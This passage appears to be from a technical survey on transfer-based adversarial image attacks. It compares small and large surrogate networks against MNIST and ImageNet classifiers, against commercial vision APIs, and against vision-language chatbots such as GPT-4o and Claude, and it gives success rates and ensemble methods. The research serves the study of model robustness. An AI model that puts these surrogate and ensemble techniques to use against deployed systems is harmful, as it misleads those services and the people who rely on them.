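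Papernot and colleagues also compared the signs of the surrogates' loss gradients with the target's. The signs usually matched at fewer pixels for surrogates whose adversarial examples transferred less well. For the surrogate with the target's design, the match improved over the rounds of querying, mainly in the centre of the image, where the digit is. This supports the idea that copying the target helps transfer by aligning the surrogate's gradients with the target's.

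The team used even smaller surrogates against targets hosted by Amazon and Google. They compared two surrogates, a neural network and a logistic regression model, which has about 7,850 parameters for MNIST. The attack used an ε of 0.3. Before the attack, the targets misclassified about 8% of digits.

| Target | Queries | Logistic regression surrogate | Neural network surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
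| Amazon | 800 | 96.2% | 87.4% |
| Amazon | 2,000, refined method | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Google | 800 | 88.9% | 84.5% |
| Google | 2,000, refined method | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| Google | 6,400 | 92.1% | 97.2% |

The refined method reverses the step λ every few rounds to keep images within the valid range of pixel values. In later rounds, it also makes new images from only a random selection of the existing ones, which stops the number of queries from doubling each round.

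With 800 queries, logistic regression did better than the network against both targets, and with 6,400 the network did better. The refined method raised logistic regression to 97.7% against Google with less than a third as many queries, so its earlier 92.1% was not the limit of its capacity. The Amazon result is less surprising, because Amazon's target was itself a logistic regression.

Tests on local targets also suggest that the queries limit how closely a surrogate matches its target. A logistic regression surrogate can represent a logistic regression target exactly, yet after nine rounds of the original method it matched only 72.0% of the target's labels on test digits. Reversing the steps raised this to 84.0%. The figures for a neural network target were 64.9% and 69.2%. The surrogate's limited capacity can't explain most of that shortfall. Amazon's logistic regression classified 92%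 of test digits correctly, so a linear surrogate should be able to match an accurate network on around 90% of them.

### Simpler and more complex surrogates than the target

The best evidence that small size does matter comes from Juuti and colleagues, who trained five MNIST network designs, with one to five layers, as surrogates for one another. They trained each pairing ten times, with seven rounds of queries. The two smallest designs are fully connected and have about 8,000 and 159,000 parameters. The other three are convolutional and have between 486,000 and 1.1 million. The rates below combine the reported rate for matching designs with the reported relative change for each mismatch.

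| Target | 1-layer surrogate | 2-layer surrogate | 3-layer surrogate | 4-layer surrogate | 5-layer surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99% | 99% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 layers | 19% | 65% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 layers | 12% | 12% | 78% | 40% | 37% |
| 4 layers | 10% | 15% | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 layers | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 16% |

Surrogates with one or two layers did badly against the convolutional targets. Against the three-layer target they reached 12%, compared with 78% for a surrogate with the target's design. The small surrogates may have had too little capacity, but they also lacked the target's convolutional layers, and the results of Papernot and colleagues suggest that this difference alone can lower transfer considerably.

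Extra capacity didn't help when the designs differed. The four-layer surrogate had three times as many parameters as the two-layer target but fooled it on only 16% of images, whereas a two-layer surrogate fooled it on 65%. Juuti and colleagues report that 19 of the 20 mismatches caused a significant drop, although two of those drops were less than 1% in relative terms.

Agreement, by contrast, was usually as high or higher when the surrogate was more complex than the target. It fell when the surrogate was simpler, sometimes below its level before any synthetic queries. Juuti and colleagues attribute the fall to a limit from learning theory, that a very simple classifier cannot reproduce a very complex one. So adding layers to a surrogate can increase its agreement with the target while making its adversarial examples transfer less well.

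The five-layer surrogate had the same design as the five-layer target and could represent it exactly, but its adversarial examples transferred only 16% of the time. More capacity could not have helped, though better queries or better training might have. In a separate MNIST test, Juuti and colleagues found that transfer kept rising in later rounds only when they tuned the training settings and used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They suspect that the other surrogates overfitted the large number of synthetic images.

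These experiments suggest that when a surrogate of moderate size fails, the cause is more likely to be the queries and training than its capacity or design. For surrogates with only one or two layers, capacity and design are harder to rule out.

### Quantised and distilled versions

A compressed network is made from the original network's weights, so an attacker who obtains one has a surrogate without querying the original. Phones and cameras often run compressed networks, while the full network may stay on a company's servers.

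Quantisation stores a network's values in fewer bits, which reduces memory but leaves the number of parameters unchanged. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial examples still transferred between full-precision and quantised networks. Transfer was sensitive to the number of bits used for the whole-number part of each value, which sets the largest value the network can store. Larger values are clipped to that maximum, which slightly weakened attacks based on the fast gradient method.

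*TREND* (2020) reduced the precision of the input image and found that transfer on CIFAR-10 was very low when the network received only one or two bits per value, and that it differed greatly by direction. At one bit, a small change to a pixel has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, so the experiment tests the effect of mismatched inputs, not of capacity.

Gradients computed through rounding can be misleading. *David and Goliath* (2024) transferred attacks from 32-bit networks to 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and reported an average gradient cosine of 0 for two of its three datasets. Yet PGD transferred much better on one of those two than on the other datasets. A cosine of 0 is also odd for a 16-bit copy, which ought to compute almost the same function. One possible cause is that a rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its exact derivative is zero and the gradient has no direction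 to compare.

Adversarial examples can transfer better from one network to another than in the opposite direction. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites evidence that binarised networks, which use one bit per weight, mask their gradients. Such a network would be a poor surrogate for a gradient attack, but the masking would not protect it from adversarial examples made on another network.

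Papernot and colleagues found this weakness in defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities to make it harder to attack. The one-step attack failed when they computed it on the distilled target, but succeeded at all three strengths of distillation when they computed it on an ordinary surrogate trained on the target's labels.

### Pruned versions

Pruning removes weights, so it tests capacity more directly. Zhao and colleagues pruned a 431,000-parameter version of LeNet on MNIST and a 1.3-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, then retrained each pruned version for at least 300 epochs. They tested attacks from the pruned networks on the originals, and from the originals on the pruned networks, as the density (the share of weights left) fell towards zero.

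| Density | From pruned to full network | From full to pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Transfers well | Transfers well |
| Low, where accuracy starts to fall | Weakens as density falls further | Marginally less effective |
| Very low | No longer effective | Low accuracy, but the pruned network is also inaccurate without an attack |

The two directions therefore differ mainly at extreme sparsity. Zhao and colleagues report the networks' accuracy under attack without filtering the images, so the low accuracy of a very sparse target is not evidence that perturbations transfer to it better.

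Moderate pruning may even help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that removing unimportant weights smooths the network, so that its gradients follow the most important features. Demontis and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring regularised surrogates.

Inherited weights probably account for part of the good transfer. When Zhao and colleagues trained two full networks from different random starts, adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, transferred on only 7% of images for LeNet and 60% for the CIFAR-10 network. They deliberately chose attacks that transfer badly, to see how much transfer would remain after compression.

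A lack of queries to the target can't explain why the sparsest networks fail as surrogates, so pruning gives the clearest sign that a surrogate needs some minimum capacity. That minimum seems to be close to the point where the network can no longer do the task, and far below the size of the full network. Long retraining may also move a sparse network's decision boundaries away from the original's. If so, this drift causes part of the failure, and the minimum capacity is even lower.

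## Tests on recent large networks and commercial services

Adversarial examples computed on a small surrogate can fool a network more than ten times the surrogate's size, and perturbations computed on publicly available image encoders can make commercial chatbots misdescribe photographs. Few of these tests also use a large surrogate against the same targets, so they rarely measure how much using a small one weakens the attack.

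### Image-recognition services in 2022

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The main surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They learned to recognise ten ImageNet classes from about 4,000 images, and some started from weights trained on all of ImageNet. A second task was to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Google's service did not offer this task.

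The researchers combined the surrogates with nine attack methods and applied each combination to 200 photographs per task. Most of the attacks used an ε of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1 (25.5 out of 255), which is large enough to leave faint visible noise.

Success is hard to define for these services because each returns several labels from its own vocabulary, with a confidence score for each. The researchers listed by hand the labels that counted as correct for each class and ignored any returned label with low confidence. The misclassification rate is the share of perturbed images for which no correct label remained. The matching rate is the share for which the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The researchers do not mention removing images that a service mislabelled before the attack.

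| Service | Misclassification rate, average attack | Matching rate, average attack | Misclassification rate, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

These rates are now of historical interest because providers keep changing their models, but the last column is still informative. For that column, the researchers moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, and redrew the noise until it fooled a surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. This method used no gradients, yet it did better than the average attack on every service. The comparison with the average is biased in favour of noise, because some of the nine attacks are designed to find the smallest change that works. But noise also did better than many of the attacks with the same ε. At this strength, much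 of the attacks' success may come from degrading the image, which an attacker can do without a good surrogate of any size.

Other results support this. The correlation between a perturbation's total length and the misclassification rate was above 0.8. The one-step attack, which moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, beat ten-step PGD by 7 points on objects. In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, however, the iterated attack usually transferred better.

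For object recognition, the surrogate's depth made almost no difference to the misclassification rate. In a regression, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 changed it by 0.2 points, less than the standard error of 0.3. Adding the attack method to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 65.6% to 89.9%, and then adding depth left it unchanged. For faces, ResNet-18 did best, with ResNet-34 about 1 point worse and ResNet-50 about 2 points worse.

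The researchers base their conclusion that a middle depth works best on two further tests. Against a VGG-16 on their own computers, ResNet-34 did better than both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.035. Against the commercial services, a VGG-16 surrogate did 7.8 points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. The researchers tested only one network at each depth, so this isolated jump could easily be a quirk of that particular VGG-16. The four VGGs also have similar parameter counts, between about 133 and 144 million, so comparing them shows little about the effect of size.

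Surrogates pretrained on ImageNet were roughly 5 points more accurate than those without pretraining. On objects, their adversarial examples had a misclassification rate 1.8 points lower and a matching rate 2 points higher. On faces, they did better on both measures. Higher accuracy therefore helped the attacker produce a particular wrong label, but did not reliably help cause errors in general.

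None of these surrogates was too small for its task. The researchers note that a two-layer network like the most complex one in Demontis and colleagues' tests classified only about 15% of images from ten classes correctly, against 10% for guessing, and they ruled it out as a surrogate.

### Small surrogates against larger ImageNet networks

Awad and colleagues assembled 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The four small surrogates in their transfer tests had between 3.5 and 8.1 million parameters. Seven of the eight targets had between 20 and 119 million, and the eighth, MobileNetV3-Large, had 5.5 million.

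The attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), computes the surrogate's gradient on a series of copies of the image that brighten from black to normal. It combines these gradients and carries over some of the direction from previous steps. Awad and colleagues applied it to 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, with an ε of 16. The last column below is an estimate corrected for the targets' ordinary errors.

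| Surrogates' training | Targets' training | Targets' accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Estimated transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |

The 80% in the last row is much higher than the 17% to 27% that Mądry and colleagues found for transfer between adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The gap is probably due mostly to the different budgets. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked with an ε of 8, whereas Awad and colleagues trained with an ε of 2 and attacked with an ε of 16. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports an average transfer rate of just 5.8% for PGD between adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at an ε of 4. Mild adversarial training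 gives little protection against strong perturbations from a similarly trained surrogate, but this result does not extend to weaker perturbations.

Among standard surrogates, the order by size does not match the order by transfer:

| Surrogate | Parameters | Average accuracy of standard targets after attack | Estimated transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 40.0% | 49% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 22.8% | 71% |
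| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 40.2% | 49% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.1 million | 28.5% | 64% |

The more accurate of the three convolutional networks were better surrogates. The usual versions of EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 classify roughly 77%, 75% and 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This fits the idea that a small surrogate works better if it generalises better, but the evidence is weak because there are only three networks and their designs differ.

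Awad and colleagues highlight three pairs from the same family as examples of strong transfer between standard networks. The table also includes the results for the adversarially trained versions.

| Surrogate and target | Target's size relative to surrogate | Target's accuracy, both standard | Estimated transfer rate | Target's accuracy, both adversarial | Estimated transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
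| EfficientNet-B0 to B7 | 13 times | 76.2% → 14.35% | 81% | 68.05% → 6.4% | 91% |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 15 times | 83.8% → 33.9% | 60% | 68.15% → 6.9% | 90% |
| DenseNet121 to 201 | 2.5 times | 74.8% → 8.45% | 89% | 64.1% → 6.85% | 89% |

A target can therefore be 13 times as large as the surrogate and still misclassify most of the perturbed images. Similarity between the two designs evidently helps the attack transfer, but an attacker who doesn't know the target's design can't be sure that the surrogate's is similar.

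Some results suggest that larger targets are harder to fool. MobileNetV3-Large, the smallest target, was the easiest to fool for three of the four standard surrogates. EfficientNetV2-L, the largest, was the hardest convolutional target for all four. But EfficientNetV2-L was also the most accurate target, and training methods may matter too. ResNet-RS-152 has the same nominal depth as ResNet-152 but a revised design and training procedure, and it was harder to fool than ResNet-152 with every standard surrogate.

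The main limit of these experiments is that all the surrogates are small, so the results don't show whether a larger network such as EfficientNet-B7 would fool the same targets more often than EfficientNet-B0. Awad and colleagues say their design can be used to study the effects of capacity and perturbation size, but they report transfer results only for small surrogates and only at an ε of 16.

### Between convolutional networks and transformers

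The same experiments roughly measure how much transfer declines when the surrogate and target are different types of network. Only one surrogate and one target were transformers, so the last row of this table describes a single pair.

| Surrogate and target | Estimated transfer rate, both standard | Estimated transfer rate, both adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 65% | 86% |
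| Convolutional to transformer | 37% | 72% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 47% | 63% |
| Transformer to transformer | 60% | 90% |

Size can't explain the difference. ViT-Tiny fooled ViT-Base on an estimated 60% of images, while DenseNet121, which has more parameters than ViT-Tiny, managed 37%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used a ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, to attack three networks more than three times as large: ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. All three targets had standard training. The attacks were ten-step PGD and OPS, which gathers gradients from transformed copies of the image. The rates are for 500 images that every network had classified correctly.

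| Surrogate and attack | ε | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 4 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 4 | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 16 | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 16 | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, OPS | 16 | – | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD | 16 | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% |

PGD fooled the ResNet-50 itself on every image at both budgets, so the low rates in the first and third rows reflect poor transfer. They are also much lower than the estimated 37% for DenseNet121 against ViT-Base at the same ε of 16. The ResNet-50 is the larger of the two surrogates, and neither figure should include many images that the target already misclassified before the attack. The attack method is the most likely reason for the difference, since Awad and colleagues also found that MIG transferred between the two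 types of network much better than PGD did. The two ViT-B targets may also have been trained differently.

With OPS at an ε of 16, replacing the ResNet-50 surrogate with ConvNeXt-B raised the success rate by 28 points against ViT-B and 29 points against Swin-B. Both surrogates attacked the same targets on the same images, a comparison missing from Awad and colleagues' work. The larger and more accurate surrogate did better here, unlike in most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101.

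But ConvNeXt-B differs from ResNet-50 in more than size. Its designers started from a ResNet and borrowed features and training methods from transformers, Swin in particular, so it resembles these targets more closely than ResNet-50 does. The smallest standard ConvNeXt has about 29 million parameters, close to ResNet-50's 26 million. Using it as the surrogate would show how much of the gain came from the design.

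The researchers doubt that success at an ε of 16 demonstrates real transfer, because a large perturbation can damage an image so badly that many networks misclassify it even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend an ε of 4, which reduced the average success rate for OPS from the ResNet-50 from 71.9% to 14.3%. When they kept ε at 16 but required a chosen wrong label, the rate was 11.7%.

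The random-noise results from commercial services support this concern, although they involved a larger ε. However, PGD from the ResNet-50 caused an average error rate of only 6.2% at an ε of 16, so a perturbation of that size does not automatically ruin an image, and its direction must matter. Adding each image's perturbation to a different image could separate the two effects, because any errors that remained would mostly be due to general damage.

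Transfer can also fail when the surrogate and target are the same size. At an ε of 4, PGD perturbations made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and perturbations made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. A direct PGD attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded on 32.2%, so its robustness alone does not explain the 0.4% rate.

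### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the language model uses to answer questions or write a description. Attackers often use as surrogates CLIP encoders, which are publicly available networks trained to match images with their captions. The attacker adjusts a picture, such as a photograph of a dog, until its embedding resembles that of a different picture.

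*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an early example, in which perturbations computed on three image encoders caused Google's Bard chatbot to misdescribe pictures, fail to detect them or refuse to answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked newer models using 12 CLIP encoders at once. (They are a different group from the one that compared five ImageNet networks in 2016.) They perturbed 100 photographs towards each of five subjects (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). An attack succeeded if the attacked model's description of the image mentioned the intended subject, even if it also mentioned the real one. The table shows success rates averaged over the five subjects.

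| Target | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 79% |

According to the paper's abstract, the success rate against GPT-4o is above 90%. At an ε of 16, the rate did exceed 90% for cats, ships and birds, but it was 89% for deer and only 52% for cars.

The Llama model has 90 billion parameters and the DeepSeek model 7 billion, yet their rates differ by only 5 or 6 points. Most of a vision-language model's parameters are in its language part, but the perturbation works by changing the image encoder's output. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much larger the attacked part is than the surrogate.

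Some targets contain the surrogate itself. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) computes its perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, and its targets include LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both use that encoder. An attack on either is close to a white-box attack on the image encoder. The study also tests models with different encoders and commercial models such as GPT-5.4, whose encoders outsiders can't inspect. If a commercial encoder was trained on similar data and in a similar way to CLIP, transfer to it may be easier than its size would suggest.

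*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* keeps the language model fixed and swaps between four encoders, all with the ViT-L/14 design. At an ε of 4, PGD on the ordinary CLIP encoder changed 35% of that system's correct answers to wrong ones. The same perturbations caused errors on at most 0.6% of questions when an adversarially trained encoder replaced it. Perturbations transferred between the three adversarially trained encoders at rates of 6% to 11.8%. As with the two ResNet-50s, equal size and the same design did not ensure transfer.

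A better attack method can succeed more often with the same surrogates. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) used three CLIP encoders as surrogates to attack Claude 3.5, and compared its method with an earlier one, M-Attack, under the same test procedure. The share of images that fooled the model rose from 52% with M-Attack to 67% with the new method, and the share that produced the intended description rose from 7% to 26%.

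*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to remove the part of the perturbation that exploits quirks of the surrogate. This raised the attack's success rate from 52.7% to 67.7% against Claude 3.5 and from 58.7% to 67.5% against GPT-4o. An attack succeeded if CLIP's similarity score for the image and the target's caption fell below a reference value, so these rates aren't comparable with those that require a chosen subject. Both studies suggest that poor transfer attributed to a weak surrogate is partly due to a weak attack, as was true of VGG-13 in the ImageNet tests.

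More recent models are still vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 misidentifying what perturbed photographs show, such as calling a panda a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. According to the paper's subtitle, the method is guided by responses, so it probably relies on queries and is not a strict transfer attack.

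### Several small surrogates in place of one large one

Attacking several surrogates together is the most obvious way to make up for the weaknesses of each. Liu and colleagues measured how much it helps, using between 1 and 64 ImageNet classifiers against seven targets that included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. The attack had an ε of 8 and had to produce a chosen wrong label. The success rate roughly followed

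success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of T adds the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. The formula must eventually break down, because the rate can't exceed 100%. With few surrogates, the results also varied a lot depending on which ones the researchers happened to draw.

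When any wrong label counted as success, the trend was visible only after ε was lowered to 2, because at larger values the success rate soon reached 100%. A single ResNet-50 with OPS reached only 14.3% at an ε of 4. The targets and attacks differ, but the contrast suggests that using many surrogates can expose shared weaknesses even when the permitted change is small.

Simply averaging the gradients works less well. Liu and colleagues found that the average became very small as they added surrogates, because the gradients pointed in different directions. Attacks designed to reduce this conflict gave them better results.

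Their surrogates ranged from very small networks such as SqueezeNet to large transformers, so the experiment doesn't test whether small ones alone would be enough. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that all the surrogates' gradients have the same length, each has alignment R with the target, and any two have alignment c with each other. The average of T gradients then has alignment

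R / √(c + (1 − c)/T)

with the target. As T grows, this approaches R/√c. More surrogates therefore help most when they have little in common with one another apart from what they share with the target.

For example, suppose a large surrogate has an alignment of 0.3 with the target and each small one has 0.14. If the small ones' alignment with one another, c, is also 0.14, it takes 12 of them to match the large one. If they share many errors, so that c is 0.5, their combined alignment with the target can never exceed 0.2, because averaging reduces variance but leaves shared bias.

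Liu and colleagues' theory has the same limit, because it assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the targets. Under that assumption, it predicts that the perturbation approaches the best possible one as T grows, with an error proportional to 1/√T. They acknowledge that their ImageNet networks do not strictly meet the assumption. A collection of only small networks would be even further from meeting it when the target is large.

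Mixing surrogate designs should help keep c low. Awad and colleagues found that DenseNet121 was the best standard surrogate against DenseNet201, ViT-Tiny against ViT-Base, and EfficientNet-B0 against the other six standard targets. They attacked from one surrogate at a time, but a combination of the three might do well against all eight targets.

Computing resources are the other constraint, because an ordinary ensemble attack needs a gradient from every surrogate at every step. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reduces the computation by using only a few CLIP encoders from a large pool at each step, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least. The attacker still has to obtain and store the whole pool. Even twelve small networks, each the size of EfficientNet-B0, have about 64 million parameters in total, nearly as many as one EfficientNet-B7.
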